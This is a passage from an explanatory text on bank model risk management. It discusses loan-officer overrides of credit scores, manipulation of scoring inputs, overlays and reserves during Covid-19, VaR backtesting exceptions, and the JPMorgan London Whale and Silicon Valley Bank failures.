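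The suppliers with the slider did worse than the control group on customers that many suppliers were competing for, and those customers paid later than before. But orders also rose much more among suppliers with the slider, so Costello and colleagues suggest that they were knowingly taking more credit risk to win sales. A bank that judged these overrides only by defaults would count them as mistakes. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), describes the results in competitive markets more favorably, saying that the slider's effects were more pronounced there.

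The study has some weaknesses as evidence about loan defaults. A customer counted as defaulting once a previously on-time payment became up to 30 days late, which is far milder than failing to repay. The researchers also had to infer slider use from later lending because the system did not save the adjustments. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that sold the scores.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a large US car lender that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, rather than adding human judgment to a score. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those underwritten by humans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human results became much worse as loans grew riskier and more complex.

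People helped most with obscure borrowers in one experiment and did worst with complicated loans in the other, most likely because they had different information. A supplier that deals with a customer every month learns things that aren't in any database, while an underwriter at a national car lender may see little beyond the application. Incentives probably matter too, since the algorithm's advantage in the car-loan experiment was larger at thresholds where underwriters had more potential for conflicts of interest.

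Pay can change how lenders use their judgment. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the average loan grew by 15%, and the default rate rose by 28%. A record of overrides from such a bank would be hard to interpret without knowing how the bank paid the people who made them.

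More recent studies reach similar conclusions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and has let loan officers make decisions based on AI recommendations since mid-2023. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, meaning knowledge that does not fit easily into a database, and less when they had conflicts of interest. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations before accepting them. This account comes from Lu's interview with his university's news service (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

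Together, these results support the pattern in the worked example. Discretion tends to help when the lender has specific information that the model lacks, and to do harm when the lender gains from approving the loan. The results also give a bank reason to treat an override based on a named fact differently from one based on a feeling.

### Discretion that leaves no override

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that forbade overrides on its consumer loans. Loan officers entered information such as the applicant's income and debts, and the system automatically refused anyone with a rating worse than the cut-off. After a refusal, officers could still change what they had entered and try again.

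Officers did this often. The 242,011 applications in the study, from May 2008 to June 2010, produced 442,255 scoring attempts. Officers made more attempts when the first one failed, and the number of attempts jumped at the cut-off. In one case, an applicant with debts of €23,000 narrowly failed. The officer raised the applicant's monthly income by €50 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

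Some changes must have been honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues checked what happened to the loans. After controlling for differences between loans, customers and officers, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed one another quickly, which fits manipulation better than careful checking. The officers earned bonuses based on the volume and terms of their loans but lost nothing if borrowers defaulted. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), a later version of the study, estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

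The bank could have discovered the problem itself. One of its risk systems recorded every scoring attempt, but the risk managers rarely looked at that system, and the official records kept only the last attempt. A bank that bans overrides should therefore count repeated scoring attempts instead, and compare the first set of inputs with the last.

Officers can also hide their judgment in a model's subjective inputs. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. The banks' shared model combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as management quality. The officer could then override the result but had to give a written reason. For about three-quarters of the ratings, a separate credit officer had to approve the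 outcome.

When loan officers knew that someone else would review their ratings, they proposed ratings that were on average about a fifth of a notch higher on an eight-notch scale. The credit officers reversed about one override in six but did little about generous answers to the seven questions. More experienced loan officers had apparently noticed this, because they raised ratings by inflating the answers rather than by using overrides.

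Brown and colleagues did not run a randomised experiment, and most of the banks applied the same approval rule to nearly all their ratings, so some of the difference may come from other features of those banks. At the one bank that used both arrangements widely, the effect was smaller and less certain once the researchers allowed for officers' experience. Whatever the exact size of the effect, closer review of overrides gives staff a reason to express the same opinion somewhere less visible. A validator should therefore also look at the distribution of subjective answers, and ask why when an officer rates nearly every client's management as above average.

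### Overrides as an early warning

Override rates are available as soon as officers make their decisions, so a bank can also use them to detect changed conditions. In the example, officers override 360 of 12,000 decisions a year, or 3%. With 1,000 decisions a month, the bank expects 30 overrides, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. A month with 45 overrides is about 2.8 standard deviations above expected. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time.

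Counting the two kinds of override separately makes the signal clearer. An ordinary month has about 13 refusals above the cut-off and 17 approvals below it. If the 45 overrides are 28 refusals and 17 approvals, the number of refusals is about 4 standard deviations above normal. The reason codes may show that most of the refused applicants work for the same employer, which has begun to lay off staff. The bank would know this at the end of January, five months before the early-arrears check on the first quarter's loans.

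If approvals below the cut-off had risen instead, the bank would check whether officers were trying to meet a quarterly target. It would also check whether a data fault, such as the one from the redesigned web form, had made the score too strict, so that officers were overriding it to approve good applicants.

The calculation assumes that officers decide independently, which they often don't. A single email from a regional manager urging caution, or one alarming story in the local newspaper, could produce 15 extra refusals. The reviewer should check the event log and speak to several officers before concluding that borrowers have changed.

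A strict limit on overrides would make the override count less useful as a warning. If the bank allowed only 30 a month, the count could not rise above 30 however worried the officers became. The bank could keep the limit but let officers record disagreements without acting on them, which would preserve the information without adding risk to the loan book.

There is little direct evidence that such an alarm works. None of these studies reports, as a main result, whether lenders' overrides became more or less accurate when the link between borrowers' data and default changed. Costello and colleagues followed their suppliers for only a few months around the start of 2019. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the Chinese lender's records go back to 2016, but people made all the decisions until 2020 and the AI made them all from 2021 to mid-2023. Officers departed from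 a model's advice only in the latest period.

The European consumer-loan study comes closest, because its data cover the financial crisis. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applicants who would have passed comfortably in December now needed better figures, and the cluster of repeated attempts moved to the new cut-off. The study shows how officers responded when the bank became more cautious, though it does not test whether they noticed that borrowers were becoming riskier. A bank that raises its cut-off after a warning should expect the same pressure on its data when it most needs those data to be accurate.

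## Responding when a model stops working, and the test of 2020

When a check breaches its trigger or overrides accumulate, the bank must decide how to respond. It can investigate the model, limit its use, add an overlay (a judgmental adjustment for a whole portfolio), switch to a benchmark model, or recalibrate, rebuild or withdraw the model. Many banks faced these choices at once in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and their responses and those of their supervisors are fairly well documented.

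### Choosing a response

A bank might set out its choices for the personal-loan score as follows. The times and approvals are illustrative.

| Response | When it suits | How fast it works | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The cause is unknown | Days to weeks | Nobody, since the validator can start at once |
| Limit use | Losses could be large and the cause is still unclear | Days | Head of risk |
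| Add an overlay | The cause is temporary, or too new to have produced data | Days to weeks | Model risk committee, after an independent review |
| Switch to a benchmark | The benchmark does not share the fault | Days if it already runs alongside, otherwise months | Model risk committee |
| Recalibrate | The score still ranks borrowers correctly but the PDs are wrong | Weeks, once there are outcomes to use | Model risk committee, after the validator's check |
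| Rebuild | The score no longer ranks borrowers correctly | Many months | Model risk committee, after full validation |
| Withdraw | Nobody can repair the model at a sensible cost | Days, if staff can decide by hand | Senior management |

The bank investigates first because the right response depends on the cause. If the data feed is faulty, the bank repairs it and keeps the existing PDs. A change in the mix of applicants requires larger reserves, but there is nothing to repair. After the layoffs in the earlier example, the score still ranked borrowers correctly, so the bank could keep the points table and replace only the PDs. Calculating new PDs takes an afternoon, but the bank has to wait a year or more for the outcomes it needs.

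Limiting a model's use is the fastest protection, but the bank loses income if the alarm is false. The lowest approved band earns about $55,000 a quarter in ordinary times. If its true PD has risen to 8%, the bank loses about $10,000 a quarter by continuing to lend there, so a halt is worthwhile only if the bank is at least 85% sure that the alarm is real. If the PD might have reached 12%, the quarterly loss would be $140,000, and a 28% chance would be enough. A validator is therefore more useful to the committee if they can estimate how large the error might be, as well as report that something is wrong.

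British supervisors distinguish between containing a problem and repairing it. The PRA's consultation draft (2022) proposed that banks set a maximum tolerance for poor performance. If a model performed worse than that, banks would apply controls such as alternative models, closer monitoring and overlays, and would recalibrate or redevelop the model. The final version, summarised in the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, calls for set procedures for under-performing models and for independent review of overlays, which the PRA calls post-model adjustments.

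The bank also has to check that a repair worked. In the 2011 guidance, which the OCC quoted in its 2021 handbook, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended running the old and adjusted models side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the next 10,000 loans produce 400 defaults, the recalibrated score's forecast of 410 is much closer than the old forecast of 260. The agencies thought an adjusted model that did no better than the original would probably need more changes or a complete redesign before replacing it.

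They also wanted adjustments to err on the side of caution, but warned that users discount output that is too cautious. A loan officer who knows that somebody has doubled every PD will quietly halve them, and nobody will then know which risk estimate the bank is using.

### Why loss models misled in 2020

A loss model forecasts how much a bank will lose on loans it has already made, and this forecast determines how much the bank sets aside in reserves. Many of these models use economic variables such as unemployment. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and loses half the value of each loan that defaults. Its model, fitted to earlier recessions, predicts a default rate of 1% when unemployment is 4%, and adds half a percentage point for each additional point of unemployment. If unemployment reaches 14%, the model predicts that 6% of loans will default, for a loss of $300 million.

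In earlier recessions, people who lost their jobs soon fell behind on their loans. In 2020, many did not, because governments made relief payments and lenders granted payment holidays. If only 1.8% of the loans default, the loss is $90 million, less than a third of the model's forecast.

The model had two separate faults. Unemployment of 14% was far outside the range in its data, so the developers were extrapolating. Relief also changed the link between unemployment and default, a case of concept drift. Fitting the model better to past recessions would not have fixed either fault.

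Recalibrating the model to the 2020 data would probably have been a mistake. If the bank refitted its model to 2020 alone, the predicted default rate would rise by only 0.08 percentage points for each extra point of unemployment. In a later recession with 9% unemployment and no special relief, the old model would predict a default rate of 3.5% and a loss of $175 million, while the refitted one would predict 1.4% and $70 million. Mixing the 2020 data with older data would shrink this gap but not close it. In its 2021 handbook, the OCC described sound planning as including a decision on whether data from unprecedented events such as pandemics belong in a model's assumptions.

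### Writing an overlay and ending it

An overlay suits this case better because the bank can remove it when relief ends. But the bank must still decide how large the overlay should be and whether it should raise or lower the reserve. In April 2020, two banks with the same loans and model could both know that the model was not built for a pandemic and still choose opposite overlays. One might expect relief to prevent most defaults and take $180 million off the reserve. The other might fear that lockdowns will do more damage than any recession in its data and add $180 million.

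| | Reserve | Actual loss | Excess reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $300 million | $90 million | $210 million |
| Overlay of −$180 million | $120 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| Overlay of +$180 million | $480 million | $90 million | $390 million |

Both banks noticed that the model had failed, but one of them made the forecast much worse. Good monitoring helps mainly with noticing a failure, which is a separate skill from correcting it.

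The bank needs a written record of the overlay to judge it later. The OCC expected banks to justify each overlay by a specific limitation of the model, to review, approve and back-test it, and to show results with and without it. The first bank would record that its model does not account for relief payments and that it expects those payments to prevent 60% of the predicted defaults, which lowers the default rate from 6% to 2.4%. It would list the reserve without the overlay, $300 million, and with it, $120 million, and name the person who proposed the overlay and the people who approved it. A year later, a reviewer can compare both figures with the actual loss of $90 million and see that the overlay removed most of the error. Relief prevented 70% of the predicted defaults, so the bank's 60% assumption was slightly too low.

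A single outcome is still weak evidence about judgment. Suppose a third bank had thought in April 2020 that it had a 60% chance of losing $90 million and a 40% chance of losing $300 million because relief ended early. A reserve equal to its expected loss of $174 million would have turned out $84 million too high, even though the reasoning was sound. The first bank's reserve came closer to the actual loss, but it would have been $180 million short if relief had ended early. A reviewer needs a series of overlays, or overlays from many banks, to distinguish skill from luck.

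An overlay also needs rules for when it ends. The bank could let it lapse after two quarters unless the committee renews it on new evidence, and remove it sooner if relief payments stop. If the first bank forgets to remove its overlay and an ordinary recession follows in which the model's 6% is right, the reserve will be $180 million too small. A bank can also make the mistake of renewing the overlay for years and never fixing the model. The OCC warned against treating overlays as a reason not to improve a model, and expected banks to correct the underlying fault through better data, recalibration or redevelopment.

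### Monitoring or the news?

Banks could hardly have missed the pandemic. It is less clear whether their monitoring would have told them about it.

The monitoring plan for the personal-loan score would probably not have raised an alert. Its calibration trigger is a default rate above 7% in the lowest approved band, and defaults were low. Its early-arrears check counts missed payments, but a borrower on a payment holiday has not missed one, so people in financial trouble would have looked like good customers. A bank could make the calibration trigger two-sided, so that a rate below 4% in that band also prompts a review. That would have shown that the PDs were too high, but only after several quarters of outcomes. The unemployment figures would have triggered an alert at once, but they were already widely known.

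The main survey evidence is a Bank of England survey from August 2020, which Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) reported in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*. About 35% of the banks said that Covid had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, which find patterns in data with less guidance from theory than traditional models. Bholat and colleagues thought large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, were the likely reason, and that these meant banks had to recalibrate traditional models too.

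According to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a shorter account of the survey, the sample had 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, so 35% is about nine banks. The survey recorded whether an effect was small or large but did not measure it, and did not ask how important the affected models were to the bank. The remaining banks may have had more robust models or may not have looked closely. Because the question was about Covid's effects, the answers also can't show whether a bank first suspected a problem because of a monitoring report or the news.

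The banks probably had only partial evidence, because by August 2020 none had a full year of outcomes on loans made since the pandemic began. Some of the models were probably used for tasks with quicker results, such as detecting fraud. For slower outcomes like default, staff must have relied on changed inputs, early arrears or their own sense that the forecasts looked wrong. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation, but this would not make loan outcomes available any sooner.

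The pandemic therefore tests how banks respond once everyone knows that conditions have changed, but it is a poor test of whether monitoring catches a hidden change. Even then, a bank with 300 models has to work out which ones are affected. If its validators have recorded the conditions under which each model may fail, the bank can search its inventory for every model that assumes a stable link between unemployment and default. Otherwise, it has to re-examine the models one by one.

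### Trading models and the supervisors' relief

Monitoring worked fastest on trading desks. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses data on value-at-risk (VaR) exceptions from 25 US banks. The nine most systemically important banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A correct 99% model should have produced fewer than one per bank that quarter.

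The losses on those days totaled about $6.3 billion, calculated as if each bank had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Actual trading results at the largest banks were positive over the period because income from heavy customer trading more than covered the losses, so a manager who watched only the profit figures would have seen nothing wrong.

Under the US rules then in force, six exceptions in a year would have raised a bank's capital multiplier from 3 to 3.5, an increase of about 17%. Until 30 September 2020, supervisors let banks keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019, which saved them about $3.3 billion of capital, or 9% of the total requirement for trading risk. Supervisors later excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March 2020. The OCC explained that supervisors considering a different adjustment generally look for a "regime shift", such as sudden abnormal changes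 in interest rates or a natural disaster.

Other supervisors took similar steps. The PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), published on 30 March, allowed British banks to offset the increase against another part of their trading capital. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended this on 30 September. The ECB (2020) temporarily lowered a separate multiplier that its supervisors set for each bank.

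To test whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran six versions of standard VaR models on simple portfolios. For an equal mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds, the best versions had six exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11. The banks' average of 6.3 was close to the best, so the researchers attributed the exceptions to the market rather than the models. The VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, rose by 24.9 points in one day, compared with 7.0 points on the worst 1% of days in 2007–09.

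Abboud and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the comparison. Banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times, which would have reduced their exceptions in March, and their portfolios were far more complicated than the test ones. Abboud and colleagues also worked for the Federal Reserve, so they were assessing a decision by their own institution, though the note gives their personal views. Their benchmark models also showed the effect of slow updating, a fault that a bank could fix even in an extraordinary market. The version that updated its data and settings every day had six exceptions, while the same type of model with week-old data and settings from 2019 had 11.

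The results show that switching to a benchmark would have helped little, because the benchmarks failed as well. But the banks' models still failed, because VaR badly understated the risk of the positions that banks held. Supervisors had a reasonable argument for relief, since higher requirements in the middle of a crash might lead banks to cut trading and lending. But by excluding the exceptions, they removed the days when conditions had changed most from the test. A bank could keep those days in its internal record, where they have no effect on its capital, and ask what the model would need to react faster.

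### Reserves built and released

US banks built large reserves against loan losses early in the pandemic and then released part of them. The FDIC (2021) reported that banks' profits fell by 36.5% in 2020, mainly because they added to reserves in the first half of the year. According to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021*, provisions (the amounts banks charge against profit to build reserves) fell by $163.3 billion, or 123.4%, in 2021. That implies provisions of about $132 billion in 2020 and about −$31 billion in 2021, when banks moved money from reserves back into profit.

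Reserves as a share of loans followed the same path. According to FDIC figures, they were 1.18% at the end of 2019, about 2.24% in the third quarter of 2020 and 1.69% a year later. Part of the initial increase came from a new accounting method, adopted by many large banks in 2020, that counts expected losses over a loan's whole life. In its report on the releases, the International Business Times said that the feared losses had not materialised.

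With hindsight, banks had reserved too much. The published totals combine model output with overlays, so they don't show who or what was wrong. Managers may have trusted models that didn't account for relief, or they may have lowered the models' loss forecasts and still been too pessimistic. They may also have been right to be cautious, because nobody in April 2020 knew how long relief would last. A bank's own records of its estimates with and without overlays could separate these explanations.

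Banks added to reserves within weeks of the shock, but the correction was slow, and they were still running reserves down at the end of 2021. Caution was easy to justify in a crisis, while a manager who wanted to release reserves had to argue that the danger had passed.

### Overlays that stayed

Overlays persisted in the euro area, although many bankers had expected them to fade as new data came in. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports on a review of 51 banks, which the ECB began in late 2022 and repeated with figures for the end of 2023. IFRS 9 is the international accounting standard for expected loan losses. Overlays made up about a quarter of the reserves on performing loans (those that borrowers were still repaying), with no visible decline since the pandemic.

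New risks had replaced the old one, and banks were using overlays for energy supply, inflation, war and climate change, for which they had little historical data. The ECB considered an overlay the best available tool in such cases, provided the bank calculated it by a sound method. It preferred an overlay to forcing a risk into a statistical model without enough data, and considered ignoring the risk the worst choice.

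This is a more favorable view of overlays than the OCC's, which treated them mostly as temporary fixes until someone corrected the model. The right view depends on whether the bank will ever get the missing data. A bank can expect to learn how new applicants from a website repay, because thousands will borrow every year. It may see one energy crisis in a generation, and the next one will probably be different. An overlay for the website applicants should therefore be temporary, while one for energy supply may need a permanent method and regular review.

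The ECB found many weak methods. About a third of the banks had no sound process for handling the relevant information and relied too much on subjective judgment. Some banks used one umbrella overlay for many risks. Others assumed that their existing models would capture new risks through GDP forecasts, but the ECB pointed out that a trade war could bankrupt particular exporters without reducing GDP.

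Another common fault was to add a lump sum to total reserves without changing the assessment of any loan. Under IFRS 9, a loan normally sits in stage 1, where the bank reserves for one year of expected losses. If the loan's risk has risen significantly, it moves to stage 2, and the bank must reserve for expected losses over the loan's whole life. Suppose a bank adds $5 million because it is worried about its restaurant loans but leaves them all in stage 1. It has treated the loans as riskier when setting total reserves but not when staging them. Only 49% of the banks let their adjustments affect staging, even in part, up from 43% in the first review. Banks with these weaker practices held lower reserves on average. The ECB took this as a sign that they were under-reserved, although some may have had safer borrowers.

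The ECB judged overlays by their methods and governance and did not compare them with the losses that followed. There is little published evidence on whether overlays make forecasts more accurate, although a bank can easily check this if it keeps its results with and without the overlay. Supervisors could pool those results across banks and years, which would help separate skill from luck.

### Do overlays let managers smooth earnings?

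Because an overlay depends on judgment, managers can use it to make profits look steadier than they are. Suppose a bank earns $700 million before provisions in a good year and $400 million in a bad one. If its managers add a $150 million overlay in the first year and release it in the second, they can report $550 million in both years, before any other losses, and investors would not see how far earnings had fallen.

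Consistent with this, the ECB found that at the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before provisions held significantly larger overlays relative to their loans. Reserves calculated by the models had no such link with profits. The ECB concluded that banks had used overlays to manage earnings, but added that this was not an argument against overlays in general.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because they compare different banks on one date, while smoothing happens within a single bank over time. Riskier lending often brings both higher profits and more exposure to new risks, so a profitable bank might need a larger overlay for honest reasons. However, riskier lending should also raise the reserves calculated by the models, and those showed no link with profits. The pattern therefore justifies suspicion and a closer look at individual banks.

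An article published by GARP, a professional association for risk managers, rejects the criticism. It says the ECB is wrong to think that overlays are open to earnings manipulation, and calls the ECB's tone alarmist because adapting to new risks has always been part of a risk manager's job. That is a fair defense of using judgment, but it doesn't explain why the overlays were larger where profits were higher.

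The US figures are a better reply. Banks that smooth their profits release reserves in bad years and build them in good ones, but US banks as a group did the opposite in 2020 and 2021. Their provisions deepened the fall in profits in 2020, and the drop in provisions accounted for most of the 90% rise in 2021. Individual banks may still have smoothed their results, but smoothing was not the main use of reserves, at least during the pandemic.

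Banks can keep overlays and still make smoothing harder. The most useful step is to set the method for calculating an overlay, and the conditions for releasing it, before anyone knows the quarter's profit. The ECB wanted finance departments more involved in overlays because accountants have long experience of risks that no model covers. But accountants also tend to know what profit the bank hopes to report, so an independent reviewer should compare each overlay with that quarter's profit before provisions, and ask for an explanation if the two keep rising and falling together.

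## Two failures in which the warning was seen: JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Managers who dislike a risk model's results can go further than applying an overlay and change the model itself. JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model in January 2012, while a trading portfolio was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) changed an assumption in April 2022, when its models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates. Measured risk fell at both banks although neither had reduced its positions. JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion and survived comfortably, while SVB failed eleven months after changing the assumption.

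### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The two main accounts of what went wrong are the bank's task force report of January 2013 and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

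JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) had a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million, where VaR is the daily loss it should exceed on only 5% of days. The CIO went over this limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for several days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. Staff told senior managers at the time that a new model was close to approval and would cut the CIO's VaR by about 44%.

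The CIO had a legitimate reason to build a new model, since new capital rules were coming and it believed the old model overstated the risk of its derivatives. But the developer worked for the traders whose risk he was measuring and, according to the task force, had never built a VaR model before. On 23 January the trader he reported to told him by email to "keep the pressure on" the bank's model reviewers. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes this email from the task force's report.

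The reviewers approved the model at the end of January. On 27 January, the first day for which the CIO used it, the unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not sold anything to bring it down, and they added heavily to their positions over the next two months.

### The reviewers' conditions

The reviewers had noticed that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. They approved it on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process and fix another significant flaw. When they looked again after the losses, they found that nobody had automated the process (radamisto, 2013, *The Importance of Excel*, a blog post that quotes the task force).

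The task force also found that the reviewers had asked for only limited back-testing and had not analysed the results thoroughly enough. It saw some evidence that they had hurried because of pressure from the CIO, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

Anyone could have asked the CIO in March whether its staff were still pasting figures between spreadsheets. But the bank let the CIO keep using the model whether or not the reviewers' conditions were met, so delaying had no consequences for the CIO. If the approval had expired after 60 days, the CIO would have had to return to the old model, which would have put it back over its limit.

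### How dividing by a sum hides volatility

After JPMorgan stopped using the model in May, its reviewers found further errors. The most serious was in a formula for the relative change in a rate, such as the chance of default implied by market prices. The formula should have subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided by their average, but according to the task force, the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average". Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every change came out at half its correct size.

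The table applies both formulas to a rate that starts at 100 and moves to 102, 99, 101 and 98 over four days.

| Move | Difference | Divided by the average (correct) | Divided by the sum (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 102 | 2 | 1.98% | 0.99% |
| 102 to 99 | −3 | −2.99% | −1.49% |
| 99 to 101 | 2 | 2.00% | 1.00% |
| 101 to 98 | −3 | −3.02% | −1.51% |
| Volatility | | 2.55% | 1.27% |

Volatility here is the square root of the average squared change. If changes follow a normal distribution, the portfolio should face a harmful move of more than 1.645 times the volatility on 5% of days. A portfolio that loses $20 million for each 1% move would have a VaR of about $84 million with the correct formula and $42 million with the wrong one. With a limit of $60 million, the error alone would make a portfolio that breached the limit appear to be well within it.

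The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and contributed to the fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million, but it could not determine how much of the fall the error caused. The error may not have affected every instrument, and changes in the estimated correlations would have offset some of its effect. The new model also differed from the old one in ways that its developer intended.

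Back-testing could have exposed an error of this size fairly quickly. If a 95% VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 20% of days instead of 5%. In a quarter of 60 trading days, the bank would expect about 12 exceptions instead of three. Without waiting a quarter, the reviewers could have run the spreadsheet on past prices, or entered two made-up rates and checked the answer with a calculator.

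### The other alarms

The CIO had limits on several risk measures, including VaR, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of those limits in the first four months of 2012. From January onwards, the unit exceeded its limit on the loss from a small widening in the gap between corporate and safe interest rates. Another measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year, reached $6.3 billion around the end of February. A CIO risk manager dismissed that figure as garbage, but it turned out to be close to the actual loss.

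The match was partly luck, since the estimate described a rare outcome and did not forecast what the portfolio would lose. But that measure had tripled since the start of January, which should have led someone outside the unit to investigate, especially when the new VaR model indicated that risk had halved.

A separate valuation control group at the CIO checked the prices that traders put on their positions, but the SEC, the US securities regulator, found the group ineffective. Traders had valued the derivatives too favourably, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after tax. Those valuations would also have weakened any back-test of the VaR model.

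On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter and returned to the old VaR model. It restated the CIO's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million, well above the January limit. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published that July, the bank described the unit's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as poor and acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

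### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

SVB lent to technology companies and held their cash. Its deposits tripled from about $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later, as investors put large sums into start-ups. The bank used much of this money to buy long-term bonds that paid low fixed rates. If interest rates rose, those bonds would lose value, while depositors could still withdraw their money at any time.

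Banks measure this mismatch with the economic value of equity, which is the present value of their assets minus the present value of their liabilities. They estimate how much this value would fall if interest rates jumped, and set a limit on the estimated fall. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that SVB had breached its limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

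In April 2022, shortly after the Federal Reserve began to raise rates, SVB changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk enough to resolve the breach. Management based the change on a consultant's study and the bank's own analysis, but the Federal Reserve considered it unsubstantiated. SVB had little historical data for so many new deposits, its customers were unlike those of other banks, and deposits tend to leave sooner when rates rise quickly.

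The growth in deposits alone cast doubt on the assumption. Of the $189 billion SVB held at the end of 2021, at most $62 billion could have been there for two years, so at least two-thirds was newer. No study of SVB's own records could show how long those newer deposits would stay, or how their owners would behave when other banks and money-market funds started paying more.

### Why a longer deposit life lowers measured risk

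Suppose interest rates are close to zero and a bank has $100 million of four-year bonds, funded by $90 million of deposits that pay no interest and $10 million of equity. Rates then rise by 2 percentage points. Each bond now pays 2% a year less than a new one, or about 8% less over four years, ignoring compounding. The bonds therefore lose about $8 million in value.

The deposits partly offset this loss, because the bank still pays nothing for money that would now cost it 2% a year elsewhere. The bank saves $1.8 million if the deposits stay for one year and $7.2 million if they stay for four, so the result depends mostly on how long the bank assumes they will stay.

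| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on bonds | Saving on deposits | Change in economic value | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −$8.0 million | $1.8 million | −$6.2 million | −62% |
| 2 years | −$8.0 million | $3.6 million | −$4.4 million | −44% |
| 3 years | −$8.0 million | $5.4 million | −$2.6 million | −26% |
| 4 years | −$8.0 million | $7.2 million | −$0.8 million | −8% |

If the limit is a fall of 30%, the bank breaches it at two years but not at three. It can quickly return to compliance by changing the assumption, without selling any bonds.

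A long assumed life can be reasonable. Many households leave money in current accounts for years regardless of interest rates, and a bank that treated all its deposits as likely to leave tomorrow would overstate its risk. But the saving lasts only while the depositors stay. If rates rise by 4.5 points, about as much as they did in the year to February 2023, the bonds in the example lose $18 million and are worth $82 million. With a four-year deposit life, the modeled fall in economic value is still only 18%, which is within the limit. If the depositors withdraw their $90 million, however, the bank is $8 million short.

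Something similar happened to SVB. Start-ups found it harder to raise money once rates rose, so they drew on their cash, and many moved what was left into interest-paying accounts. According to the bank's annual accounts, its interest-free deposits fell from $126 billion to $81 billion during 2022. The assumed saving depended on these deposits, so a monthly comparison of forecast and actual balances would have given SVB good reason to revisit the assumption well before the end of the year.

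SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates, because its managers were more worried about losing income if rates fell. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

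The changed assumption removed a formal reason to cut the exposure when doing so was still fairly cheap, but it did not cause the run by itself. SVB had been in breach several times since 2017 without fixing the mismatch, so it might have ignored another breach in 2022. It also depended heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners had strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

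### What supervisors saw

Supervisors had evidence of the problem in both cases. JPMorgan sent the OCC regular reports showing that the CIO had breached its limits and that a new model had sharply lowered its VaR. The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC did not notice or investigate at the time. It also criticised the bank for omitting important information about the portfolio from what it gave the OCC.

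Federal Reserve examiners identified weaknesses in SVB's management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they finished the downgrade. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings of all kinds, about three times as many as similar banks.

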